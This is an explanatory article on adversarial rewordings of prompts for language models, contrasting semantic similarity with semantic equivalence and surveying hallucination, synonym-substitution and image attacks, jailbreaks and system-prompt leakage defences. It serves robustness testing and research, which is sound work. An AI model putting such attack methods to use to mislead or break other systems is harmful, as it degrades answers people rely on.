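# Adversarial rewording of prompts: semantic similarity and semantic equivalence

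## What is an adversarial rewording of a prompt?

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives to a large language model. A rewording of a prompt is adversarial when someone chooses it because it makes the model's answer worse. Researchers look for such rewordings to learn how much a model's answers depend on phrasing. If a model solves a problem in one wording but fails in another, it has a weakness that a test with only one wording per problem would miss. But this conclusion holds only if the two wordings mean the same thing, and it is easy to change the meaning without noticing.

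Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, use a school algebra problem to show how this happens. The original prompt is "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" Compare it with two rewordings:

- "What is the value of p in 24 = 3p?"
- "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

The 3p prompt differs from the original by one character, but its answer is 8 instead of 12. The doubling prompt has a different sentence structure and no equation, but its answer is still 12. The 3p prompt is therefore a different question from the original, even though it looks more like it than the doubling prompt does. It has high *semantic similarity* to the original, which is the degree to which two texts are close in topic and content. The doubling prompt has *semantic equivalence* to the original, a yes-or-no relation that holds when any correct answer to one prompt is also a correct answer to the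 other.

Liang and colleagues gave a model the original question with four options (4, 8, 12 and 24). The model chose 12 and explained that one divides 24 by 2. Given the doubling prompt and the same options, it wrongly chose 8, offered a garbled chain of divisions, and added that doubling 8 gives 24. A tester who only counts how often the answer changes from 12 would score this as a successful attack, but would also score an answer of 8 to the 3p prompt as one, even though 8 is the correct answer there.

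### From images to text

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labelled correctly and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The classifier then labelled the image a gibbon, although a person still sees the same panda.

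In their explanation, part of a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change raises the total, which grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and 100,000 pixel values, the total grows by 7, though no single pixel changes enough to see. Newer models are also vulnerable. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered ten leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, with barely visible image changes that succeeded 77% of the time on average.

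*Adversarial examples* are inputs that someone designs to cause a mistake, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) stresses. They do not have to be imperceptible, though people commonly believe they do. The correct answer must, however, stay the same when the input is altered. The image experiments meet this requirement by using invisible changes. If nobody can see a difference between two pictures, the correct label must be the same for both, so a changed label is an error. Researchers can keep the correct label the same by limiting the distance between the pictures. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the original and the altered picture as two lists of numbers whose difference is very small.

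Text offers no such shortcut, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount and a reader can see when it has been changed. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, add that replacing one word can drastically alter a document's meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, illustrate this with a line from Shakespeare. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" leaves the line grammatical and nearly identical to the original but changes its meaning.

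Text attacks therefore need an explicit rule for what counts as the same input. Morris and colleagues propose that a successful attack must fool the model and satisfy constraints that the experimenter states in advance. These can concern meaning, grammar, the number of changed characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which constraints matter depends on the attack's purpose. For instance, someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while other attackers can accept misspellings. Tests of a model's reliability always need the constraint on meaning. As the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out, an adversarial example defeats its purpose if the correct output changes along with the model's output.

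Two altered film reviews show the difference between a rewording that keeps the original meaning and one that arguably doesn't. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative. One review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the classifier called it negative with 78% confidence. The attack made the acting and plot "horrific" and the choice of actors "horrifying", and changed a few other words. The classifier then called the review positive, though it was still clearly negative. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of these altered reviews, 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment. In the second example, TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms until a classifier errs, turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The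 classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which is arguably correct, since a reader could easily take the new sentence as a complaint.

Some changes to a text are invisible to readers. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, inserted invisible characters or replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, so the text looked the same on screen. One such change could significantly reduce a vulnerable system's performance, and three could break most of the systems they tried. The rule used for images, that the change must be imperceptible, works for these attacks too. But Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many language models kept notable performance even when invisible characters outnumbered the visible ones several times over. Adding invisible characters also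 doesn't reword a prompt. When the words themselves change, someone has to judge whether the prompt still asks the same question.

### Four kinds of attack

Liang and colleagues study hallucinations, meaning answers that are false or misrepresent the prompt. They sort methods of provoking hallucinations into four kinds, based on whether the altered prompt still asks the original question and whether it reads like something a person would write.

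| Kind of attack | Example | Same question? | Reads normally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? with@Now"! | Sometimes | No |
| Trivial | Respond falsely: What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? | No | Yes |
| Meaning-shift | What is the value of p in 24 = 3p? | No | Yes |
| Equivalent | If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | Yes | Yes |

In a trivial attack, the prompt is reworded to request a wrong answer, and the model gives one. The model has followed its instructions, as it should, so the result shows nothing about how it responds to people who want the truth.

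Meaning-shift attacks are more misleading because the altered prompt looks like a fair test. In the 3p prompt, the change is obvious once someone points to the digit. A subtler change keeps the equation 24 = 2p but asks for the value of 2p instead of p. Every symbol of the original is still there, but the correct answer is now 24, which is also one of the four options. A program that scores answers against 12 would count 24 as a hallucination even though the model read the question correctly.

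Gibberish attacks are a debatable case. Stray characters at the end of a prompt often leave the question readable, and a model that then answers 8 has made a real error. Liang and colleagues object that no ordinary user types such things, so the error is weak evidence of how hallucinations arise in practice. That objection seems right for reliability but is less persuasive for security, since an attacker will type whatever works. It is also less persuasive for *jailbreaks*, attempts to get a model to produce content that its makers trained it to refuse. The attacker wants that content and does not care whether the prompt keeps its original meaning. Many of the methods that researchers use to provoke hallucinations began as jailbreaks, which helps explain why they can change the meaning of the question.

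An equivalent rewording keeps the question and the correct answer the same, and is a prompt that a student or customer might really send. If the model answered the original correctly but fails on the rewording, the cause is either the change in wording or the randomness with which many models pick their words. This is the only kind of attack that clearly shows a fault in how the model handles ordinary language.

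### Basic terms

To compare texts, a program usually turns them into numbers first. An *encoder* is a model that represents a text as a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. The list has the same length whether the text is three words or thirty, so the program can compare any two texts by comparing their embeddings.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is *cosine similarity*, which treats each embedding as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them. To calculate it, we multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows. A score of 1 means that the arrows point the same way. In an example with invented numbers, an encoder represents the original algebra prompt as (4, 3), the 3p prompt as (3, 4) and the doubling prompt as (0, 5). Each arrow has length 5, so the original and the 3p prompt score (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, while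 the original and the doubling prompt score (0 + 15) / 25 = 0.60. Real embeddings have far more entries and real scores for these prompts would differ, but the arithmetic is the same.

A *similarity threshold* is the score above which a system accepts two texts as close enough. With the invented scores, a threshold of 0.80 would accept the 3p prompt and reject the doubling prompt, the reverse of what a tester wants. There is no standard value. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) notes that thresholds vary across earlier work. It also notes that encoders with different training spread their scores differently, so a score of 0.85 may not indicate the same degree of similarity from one encoder to another.

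One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" entails "A runner wants to head for the finish line", but the reverse fails because the runner in the second sentence might not be wearing purple. Entailment is *mutual* when it holds in both directions. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses mutual entailment as its test for semantic equivalence between prompts. Some of its searches use a cosine similarity threshold as a proxy, because they generate thousands of candidates and checking each one for entailment with a language model would take too much computation. Mutual entailment still determines which attacks count at the end.

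The *attack success rate* is the share of test items on which an attack causes the intended failure. If an attack causes wrong answers on 50 of 200 questions, the rate is 25%. The rate can change greatly with the number of tries the attacker gets and how strictly the experimenter checks the altered text. Liang and colleagues report a best-of-30 rate, which counts a question if any of 30 tries succeeds. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its checks on meaning and grammar, raising the minimum similarity between whole sentences to 0.98 among other changes. On one set of film reviews, the success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Both versions attacked the same kind of classifier, so most of its apparent fragility had come from lenient checks.

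### Who needs the distinction

The requirement that a rewording preserve what the user is asking matters most directly to people who test models. Sharma and colleagues test whether systems that answer from documents supplied with the question stay faithful to those documents when users phrase things differently. If a rewording also changes what the user is asking, the researchers can't tell whether a change in faithfulness came from the new wording or the new request.

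A similar worry arises when a language model acts as a judge and grades other models' output. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested whether grades held steady across several versions of each judge's instructions. The versions had an average similarity of 0.93, above the 0.80 that the paper describes as a common threshold. Three people also rated whether the prompts in each pair call for the same evaluation task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The two scales are not comparable, and only the human ratings directly address whether the task stayed the same.

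Defenders who train on reworded text also need the rewording to preserve meaning. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that is trained on paraphrases to make it robust to light rewriting. The training set included only paraphrases with a similarity score of at least 0.85. In the paper's trials, lower thresholds let in paraphrases with altered meanings, and higher ones removed the variety that made the paraphrases useful.

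For some defensive work, similarity is more useful than equivalence. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers attempts to extract the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. The defence links similar queries so that a run of related probes shows up as a cluster, even if the probes ask different questions. With a similarity threshold of 90% or more, the defence missed links between related probes, and at 60 to 70% it picked up noise, so the researchers settled on 80%.

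The distinction also matters in systems that match prompts. A *semantic cache* stores past prompts with their answers. When a new prompt's similarity to a stored one is above the threshold, the cache returns the stored answer without running the model again. Suppose the cache holds the original algebra question with its answer, 12. If it fails to match the doubling prompt, the model runs once unnecessarily. The user gets a wrong answer if the cache matches the 3p prompt, because it returns 12 when the answer is 8.

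## When do two prompts ask the same question?

Mutual entailment is a good test for statements because statements are true or false. "Paul is taller than Nina" and "Nina is shorter than Paul" are equivalent because neither can be true while the other is false. Prompts are harder to compare because questions and instructions, such as "Who is taller, Paul or Nina?" and "Summarise this letter," are neither true nor false. We therefore need a criterion other than truth to decide when two prompts are equivalent.

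### Questions and their possible answers

Most theories define a question's meaning in terms of its answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in 1973 that a question presents a choice between propositions, and that its meaning is the set of propositions that could answer it. On this view, two questions are the same if they have the same possible answers.

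The set has to contain possible answers, not just the correct one, because two different questions can have the same correct answer. "Jimmy Carter" is the correct answer to both "Who was the US president in 1978?" and "Who was the US president in 1979?", but the correct answers would have differed if Carter had left office at the end of 1978.

It is hard to decide what counts as a possible answer in Hamblin's account. Someone who hears "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" might reply "Paul is coming", "Only Paul and Nina are coming", "Some girls from my class are coming" or "I don't know". Only the first is a possible answer in Hamblin's theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the theory gives no clear reason for excluding the rest.

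The philosophers Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof avoided this problem in 1984 by considering only complete answers. They grouped all the ways things could be, putting two possibilities in the same group if the question has the same complete true answer in both. The groups don't overlap and together cover every possibility, so they form a *partition*, which Groenendijk and Stokhof took to be the meaning of the question.

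Suppose John and Mary are the only people who might go to a party. There are four possibilities: both go, only John goes, only Mary goes, or neither goes. "Who is going?" puts each possibility in its own group. "Is John going?" divides them into just two groups, those in which John goes and those in which he doesn't.

One question entails another if every complete answer to the first also settles the second. "Who is going to the party?" entails "Is John going?", because a full guest list shows whether John is going. The reverse doesn't hold, because knowing whether John is going doesn't settle whether Mary is. Shan and ten Cate use a similar example in *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*. Two questions are equivalent if each entails the other, which happens exactly when they partition the possibilities in the same way.

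This standard is sometimes too loose for testing language models. "Who is going?" and "Who is staying at home?" have the same partition, since a complete answer to either settles the other. But the short reply "Only John" means opposite things after the two questions. If one question were reworded as the other, a program that scores short replies against a fixed answer key would mark a model wrong for answering the reworded question correctly. Hamblin's account separates the two questions, because "John is going" is a possible answer to the first and "John is staying at home" is a possible answer to the second. The simpler rule that any correct answer to one prompt must also correctly answer the other separates them too, if we apply it to the replies a model would actually give.

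Some questions are hard to represent as a partition. If someone asks "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" and Ann is not coming, it is unclear what the complete answer would be. "Ann isn't coming" makes the question moot without settling it in the way the speaker hoped. Ciardelli (2017), in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, argues for explaining a question's meaning by what it takes to resolve it, just as we explain a statement's meaning by what it takes to make it true. On this view, two questions are equivalent if the same information would resolve both.

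### Question entailment in a medical search system

Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019) use "entails" in the opposite direction from Groenendijk and Stokhof. In *A question-entailment approach to question answering*, they say that one question entails another if every answer to the second also answers the first, at least in part. They define it this way because their system takes a patient's new question and searches a collection of 47,457 already answered medical questions for one whose answer it can reuse.

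Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman give the example of a 75-year-old who has had ringing in the ears since middle age and asks for the latest news on the condition. This question entails the stored question "What is the latest research on Tinnitus?", which leaves out the patient's age and history. They want their system to drop such details because an answer to the more general question is still relevant to the patient.

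The medical definition of entailment allows partial answers, so two clearly different questions can entail each other. "John is going" partly answers "Who is going?", and a full guest list completely answers "Is John going?" Allowing partial answers does little harm in a search system, because a partly relevant answer may still help, but a test for equivalence has to require complete answers in both directions.

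### Why a shared answer is not enough

The equations 24 = 2p and 36 = 3p both give p = 12, so a program that checks only the final answer would accept "What is the value of p in 36 = 3p?" as a rewording of the original algebra prompt. We can't show that these two questions differ by imagining that events had gone another way, as we could with the two questions about presidents, because both equations would still give p = 12.

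Theories based on possible situations handle arithmetic badly because the answer to an arithmetic question never varies. In the partition theory, the question about 24 = 2p therefore has only one group, as do the questions about 36 = 3p and even 24 = 3p, whose answer is 8. Taken strictly, the theory makes all three the same question. Shan and ten Cate quote the linguists James Higginbotham and Robert May, who noticed in 1981 that such theories can't distinguish "What is the sum of 16 and 2?" from "What is the product of 3 and 6?" Higginbotham and May preferred to identify a question by its linguistic form. But that is too strict, because it makes every rewording a new question, including the harmless "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

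A tester needs a standard between these extremes, one that accepts the doubling prompt and rejects 36 = 3p. One such standard counts the reasoning as part of the answer. Liang and colleagues ask their models for a reason as well as a choice. "12, because 24 divided by 2 is 12" is a good response to both the original and the doubling prompt, but its reasoning is wrong for 36 = 3p.

The equations 24 = 2p and 36 = 3p have the same answer but require different calculations. If a model solves the first and fails on the second, it may be worse at dividing by 3, so the failure wouldn't be evidence that it is sensitive to wording.

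Conversely, a change can keep the meaning of a text but alter the correct answer. Morris and colleagues imagine a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether it is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its old synonym "wherefore" can preserve the passage's meaning, but it changes the correct label from Modern to Early Modern because the task is about wording. The same applies if a prompt asks how many letters a sentence has or whether two lines rhyme. Equivalence therefore has to hold for the whole prompt, meaning the instruction together with the text it applies to.

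### Instructions

Many prompts are instructions with no single correct answer, such as "Write a poem about the sea". We can compare them by the responses that would fulfil them. Two instructions are equivalent if every response that fulfils one also fulfils the other. If this holds in only one direction, one instruction entails the other, but they are not equivalent. For example, every response that fulfils "Name three causes of the First World War" also fulfils "Name a cause of the First World War", but a response that names only one cause does not fulfil the first instruction.

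This approach covers questions too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle treated asking a question as a kind of request, and Lennart Åqvist analysed it as a command to make sure the speaker knows the answer. On both views, a question is an instruction that a correct answer fulfils.

Considering fulfilment also reveals changes that comparing final answers would miss. Liang and colleagues list a meaning-shift attack that adds a request to the original algebra question: "Include brief mention of balance or symmetry". The value of p is still 12, but a response of just "12", which fully answered the original question, now ignores the added request.

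### How context affects equivalence

Two prompts can be equivalent in one setting and not in another. Shan and ten Cate give the example of "Who got invited?" and "Who is going?" In general these are different questions, but if everyone in the conversation knows that all the invited guests are going and nobody else is, an answer to one also answers the other.

Answer options can have a similar effect. "Where does Jones live?" could ask for a country, a city or a street. If the options are Italy, Spain and Germany, the question means the same as "In which country does Jones live?" Without the options, "Madrid" would be a good answer to the first question but an odd one to the second.

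Whether two terms are interchangeable can depend on the field or the reader. Casual writers may use "percentage" and "ratio" loosely, but Sharma and colleagues tell their equivalence checker, a language model that judges whether two prompts are equivalent, to treat a request for percentage shares as different from a request for ratios. "Maize" and "corn" are interchangeable only for some readers, because in Britain "corn" can mean wheat or other cereals.

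A checker can make mistakes if it lacks context that the tested model has. Liang and colleagues give their checker the four answer options and the correct answer. Sharma and colleagues give theirs the two queries but not the document that the model must answer from.

An example from Sharma and colleagues shows that whether two queries are equivalent can depend on the document. The original query is "What was the initial suspected cause of the 2017 Pohang earthquake?" The document says that people first suspected the Yangsan Fault, that South Korea's weather agency named another fault some days later, and that a research institute blamed an unknown one. The reworded query is "What was the leading theory for what triggered the 2017 Pohang earthquake?" A reader without the document might think the two questions are the same, but dropping "initial" matters here because the document describes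 a disagreement and names no leading theory. The model MiniMax M2.1 answered the original correctly and replied to the rewording that it could not answer from the passages. Sharma and colleagues present this as a successful attack, but the model's reply seems reasonable.

### Presuppositions, additions and omissions

The Pohang rewording also changes what the question presupposes. A question *presupposes* a statement if it has a true answer only when that statement is true, a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel. For example, "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting happened. If it didn't, the right response is to say so, which corrects the question instead of answering it. Unlike the original, the reworded Pohang query presupposes that one theory was in the lead. When a rewording adds a false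 presupposition, a model that points this out has behaved well, but a program that compares its reply with the old answer would record a failure.

Added information often narrows a question. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" became "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?" The new condition could exclude some competitors. The company's filing lists banks, private equity funds and other kinds of institution without specifying which are in its industry, so it is unclear whether the tested model was wrong to reply that it could not answer.

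An addition can also make a question easier. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of 400 paraphrases written by a language model that was told to keep every number, name, structural feature and correct answer. In 13 of them, the numbers no longer matched the original. One paraphrase replaced "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3". This follows from the original and leaves the final answer unchanged, but it does one of the subtractions for the reader. As a test of arithmetic, the paraphrase is a different and easier problem.

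Omissions tend to widen a question or leave more to the reader's judgement. One of Sharma and colleagues' queries asks for a list of "all the subsidiaries" of Citizens & Northern Corporation that its annual filing mentions. The rewording asks what its subsidiary companies are, according to the filing. GPT-5-nano named five companies in response to the original and three in response to the rewording. The filing describes only those three as the corporation's own subsidiaries, and the other two belong to its bank. The words "all" and "mentioned" in the original make it natural to include the bank's two, but a list of three is a defensible answer to the rewording, even on Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory that a question calls for a complete answer.

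Leaving something out of a prompt changes the question if some response would be correct for one version and incorrect for the other. Dropping "please" doesn't change the question, but dropping a patient's age does if the right treatment varies with age.

### Two checklists

Researchers who use a language model to check equivalence have to write these requirements as instructions. Liang and colleagues gave their checker five criteria. Sharma and colleagues kept those five with some changes, added a sixth on terminology, and listed three grounds for rejection.

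| Subject | Liang and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Each question entails the other | Each query entails the other |
| Added information | Nothing beyond the original question and the answer options | Nothing irrelevant; anything new must be important to the question and not contradict it |
| Omitted information | No key information is missing | No key information is missing |
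| Meaning | The original meaning stays the same | The original meaning stays the same in the context of the field |
| Answer | The correct answer is the same | The correct answer is the same |
| Terminology | No criterion | Technical terms stay equivalent |
| Grounds for rejection | Failure on any criterion | The new query adds irrelevant information, assumes additional knowledge, or asks for different details |

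The criteria overlap a good deal. If two questions entail each other, they should also have the same meaning, and a rewording that omits key information will usually fail the entailment criterion too. But a rewording can meet one criterion and fail another. In the partition theory, 24 = 2p and 24 = 3p entail each other, yet they fail the criterion about answers because their answers differ. The 36 = 3p prompt has the same answer as 24 = 2p, but it replaces 24 and 2 with 36 and 3, so it fails the criteria about added and omitted information. Liang and colleagues accept a rewording only if it meets all five criteria, so a redundant criterion can't make their test more lenient.

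Vagueness is a bigger problem. Neither checklist explains what it means for one question to entail another. Sharma and colleagues do write their definition as a formula:

Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) ∧ Entail(q′ ⇒ q)

Here q is the original query, q′ is the rewording, and ∧ means "and". Each Entail term is 1 if the entailment holds and 0 if it doesn't. A language model supplies these values, so the formula is only as exact as the model's judgement. "Key information" is also open to interpretation, since someone has to decide whether "initial" was key to the Pohang query. The criterion about meaning is nearly circular, because the checker has to decide whether two questions mean the same by considering whether the meaning has stayed the same.

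The checklists differ mainly on added information. Liang and colleagues forbid it unless it already appears in the answer options, while Sharma and colleagues allow it if it is important and doesn't contradict the question. Some leniency is arguably reasonable, since spelling out an abbreviation adds words without changing the request. But important additions are the most likely to change the answer. The added phrase "belong to the same industry" is important to the question about Hercules Capital and contradicts nothing in it, so it meets Sharma and colleagues' criterion. A checker could still reject it for assuming additional knowledge, and the instructions don't specify which rule takes priority.

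*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a checker with a somewhat different emphasis. It must decide whether the two questions are interchangeable in the same context, whether they rest on the same assumptions, and whether the same response could answer both. It must also reject rewordings that add or remove constraints. The criterion about assumptions covers presuppositions, which neither of the longer checklists mentions by name, although Sharma and colleagues' rule against assuming additional knowledge comes close.

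### How a chain of rewordings can change the question

Equivalence is *transitive*: if A is equivalent to B, and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. This follows from the definition, because any correct answer to A is also correct for B, and therefore for C. Within a fixed context, the last prompt in a chain of equivalent rewordings still asks the original question, however long the chain is.

A similarity threshold between successive prompts does not guarantee that the last prompt is similar to the first. Suppose a system accepts a rewording if its cosine similarity to the previous prompt is at least 0.95, which allows the embedding to turn by about 18 degrees. If the embedding turns 18 degrees in the same direction at every step, each new prompt has a similarity of 0.951 to the one before, so the system accepts it. But the similarity to the original prompt falls from 0.95 after the first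 step to 0.81, 0.59, 0.31 and finally 0 after the fifth, when the embedding is at right angles to the original.

A chain in words shows how the question itself can change:

1. What is the wild progenitor of maize?
2. What is the wild ancestor of corn?
3. What did corn originally come from?
4. Where did corn originally come from?
5. Where does corn come from today?

The answer to the first two prompts is teosinte, a wild grass. Teosinte is still a good answer to the third, although the question is looser without "wild". The fourth asks for a place, so the answer is Mexico. The fifth asks about present-day farming, and a good answer would name the United States, China and Brazil. Each step changes only a few words, but the last prompt is unrelated to the plant's ancestry. A strict checker would stop the chain at the fourth prompt, because "Mexico" answers that prompt but not the third.

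The first prompt in this invented chain comes from a real chain that Liang and colleagues print to show how their search develops. The real chain ends with "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" It stays on the subject, but "wild" disappears after the third prompt, and "ancient" and then "historical" replace it. An early farmed variety would be a historical plant and an ancestor of modern maize, but not a wild one. Whether this changes the question depends on whether the answer options include such a plant.

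The method limits drift by checking every candidate against the original prompt rather than the previous step. An imperfect checker may accept a small loss of meaning at each step, and these losses would add up if it compared each prompt only with the one before it.

Experiments on repeated rephrasing have produced different results about how far models drift. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Scores comparing the results with the originals fell quickly, and fastest when three different models took turns. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that similarity to the original text dropped at the first paraphrase but then, for most models, fell only slightly. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some chains kept drifting, while others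 settled into a short cycle of repeated wordings. These experiments tracked drift with similarity measures, which show how far the texts moved but not at which step, if any, the meaning changed. For example, a chain could lose a word like "initial" in its first paraphrase and then settle into a stable cycle.

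## Why do similarity scores miss a change of question?

An encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity compares only those lists. If changing a word barely alters the list, the score stays high, even when the new word changes the question. This happens often, partly because of how encoders combine words and what their training rewards.

### From tokens to one vector

An encoder first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, or *vector*, for each one. A series of layers then adjusts each vector to reflect the tokens around it, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". Finally, the encoder produces one embedding from the token vectors. Many encoders average them entry by entry. Others use the vector of a single token, often the first or last, which by then includes information from the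 rest of the text.

In principle, the layers could make a "not" move the whole embedding a long way, but whether they do depends on training. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) makes the general point that which texts a model scores as similar depends entirely on its training, so no encoder is best for every purpose.

### What training rewards

Most encoders start from a language model trained to predict missing words or sentences from their context. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this training gives opposites such as "good" and "bad" similar vectors, because both words fit at the end of "This movie is so". The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which many text attacks use to check their rewordings, gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. With "tasty" in place of "good", the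 similarity was 0.89.

Developers then usually train the encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Training moves the embeddings of each pair closer together and pushes unrelated texts away. Most unrelated texts are about a different topic, so an encoder can do well by recognising the topic. It rarely has to distinguish "24 = 2p" from "24 = 3p" unless the developers add *hard negatives*, which are texts that look like matches but aren't.

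A third kind of training material comes from semantic textual similarity datasets, in which people rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5. A 5 means the sentences mean the same thing, and a 4 means they differ only in unimportant details. A 3 means they are roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing. A 2 means they share only some details, a 1 means they share only a topic, and a 0 means they are unrelated.

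A common way to train on these ratings is to divide them by 5 and adjust the encoder until its cosine similarities match. Two sentences that differ in an important detail then have a target of about 0.6, not 0. Most raters would probably give the 2p and 3p prompts a 2 or a 3, although they are different questions. An encoder that gives them a middling score is therefore consistent with its training, but it is a mistake to use that score to judge whether the prompts are equivalent.

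### A toy calculation

A toy model shows how averaging can hide a change of question. It leaves out the layers that adjust each vector to its context, so its numbers illustrate the effect but are not estimates of a real encoder's output.

Suppose a prompt has n words, each with a vector of length 1, and that all these vectors are at right angles to one another. The embedding of the prompt is their average. Now swap one word for another whose vector has cosine c with the old one and is at right angles to the rest. The similarity between the two prompts is:

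similarity = (n − 1 + c) / n

To see why, we can use sums instead of averages, since dividing by n doesn't change the angle. When we take the dot product of the two sums, each of the n − 1 unchanged words contributes 1, the swapped pair contributes c, and all other combinations contribute 0. Each sum has length √n, so we divide the dot product by n to get the cosine.

"What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" has ten words, counting "24", "=" and "2p". If the vectors for "2p" and "3p" have a cosine of 0.6, changing one to the other gives a similarity of (9 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.96. Replacing "value" with a harmless synonym that also has a cosine of 0.6 gives the same score, because the formula doesn't account for whether a swap changes the question. Even if the new word's vector points in the opposite direction (c = −1), the similarity is still 0.80. A swap lowers the score even less in a longer prompt.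 With 50 words and c = 0.6, the similarity is 0.992.

The toy encoder can score a faithful rewording below a prompt that asks a different question. If someone replaces all ten words with synonyms at c = 0.6, the similarity falls to 0.60. The doubling prompt, "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", scores 0.76 even if we treat all different words as unrelated. The encoder also ignores word order, so "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" have a similarity of 1.

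Real encoders take context and word order into account, but some older ones behaved much like the toy. *COSTRA 1.0* (2019) tested LASER, a multilingual encoder, on sentences that people had rewritten in various ways. Sentences with the opposite meaning had an average similarity of 0.902 to the originals, while paraphrases had only 0.827. Across the types of rewriting, average similarity correlated at 0.934 with a simple measure of how much the spelling had changed.

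One example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) shows how little a negation can affect the similarity score between long sentences. The original sentence says that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. SONAR, another multilingual encoder, gave it a similarity of 0.96 with a version that says "may very well be available". Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

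### Synonym attacks that changed the meaning

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, and the checks meant to preserve the meaning. The attacks and encoders are now old, but the study shows in detail how bad swaps arise and why similarity scores fail to catch them.

The PWWS attack takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense, but it ignores the groups. In the film review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" is a suitable synonym. "Urge" is a synonym only in a different sense, as when a travel agent recommends against travelling, but PWWS treats it as an equally good replacement.

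Chiang and Lee looked at 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool a topic classifier. Of the 26,600 word swaps, 20.2% used a synonym in the right sense, 75.4% used a synonym in a wrong sense, and 3.8% used a different form of the same word, which was usually ungrammatical. One wrong-sense swap replaced blood with "lineage" in an item about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood. These percentages are uncertain because the sense of each original word was decided by an automatic tool, and such tools make mistakes. Some wrong-sense synonyms may also read acceptably in context.

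PWWS has no similarity check, so Chiang and Lee then tested whether one would help. They took news items that TextFooler had attacked and tried different kinds of replacement for the words it had changed. They first tested how well a threshold on the cosine similarity between single-word vectors could separate right-sense synonyms from other replacements. They measured this by the area under the *precision-recall curve*. For each threshold, this curve shows what share of the accepted words are right-sense synonyms and what share of the right-sense synonyms are accepted. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and random guessing gives 0.5 in this test.

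The area was only 0.627 for separating right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms. It was 0.980 for antonyms, but the word vectors came from a method designed to push antonyms apart. This advantage disappeared when Chiang and Lee compared sentence embeddings from USE. When they replaced between one and ten words in each item, the average similarity under antonym swaps stayed close to the average under synonym swaps. Whether the synonyms had the right sense also made no difference.

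Even when Chiang and Lee swapped in random common words, the average similarity mostly stayed above 0.80. Attacks often set their thresholds at about 0.85 or lower, so many nonsensical swaps could pass. These scores covered only a window of seven words on either side of each swap. Comparing the whole text gave even higher scores, as we would expect from the toy formula with a larger n. Other encoders behaved similarly, which Chiang and Lee attribute to a lack of training on sentences that share most of their words.

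### Separating shared words from shared meaning

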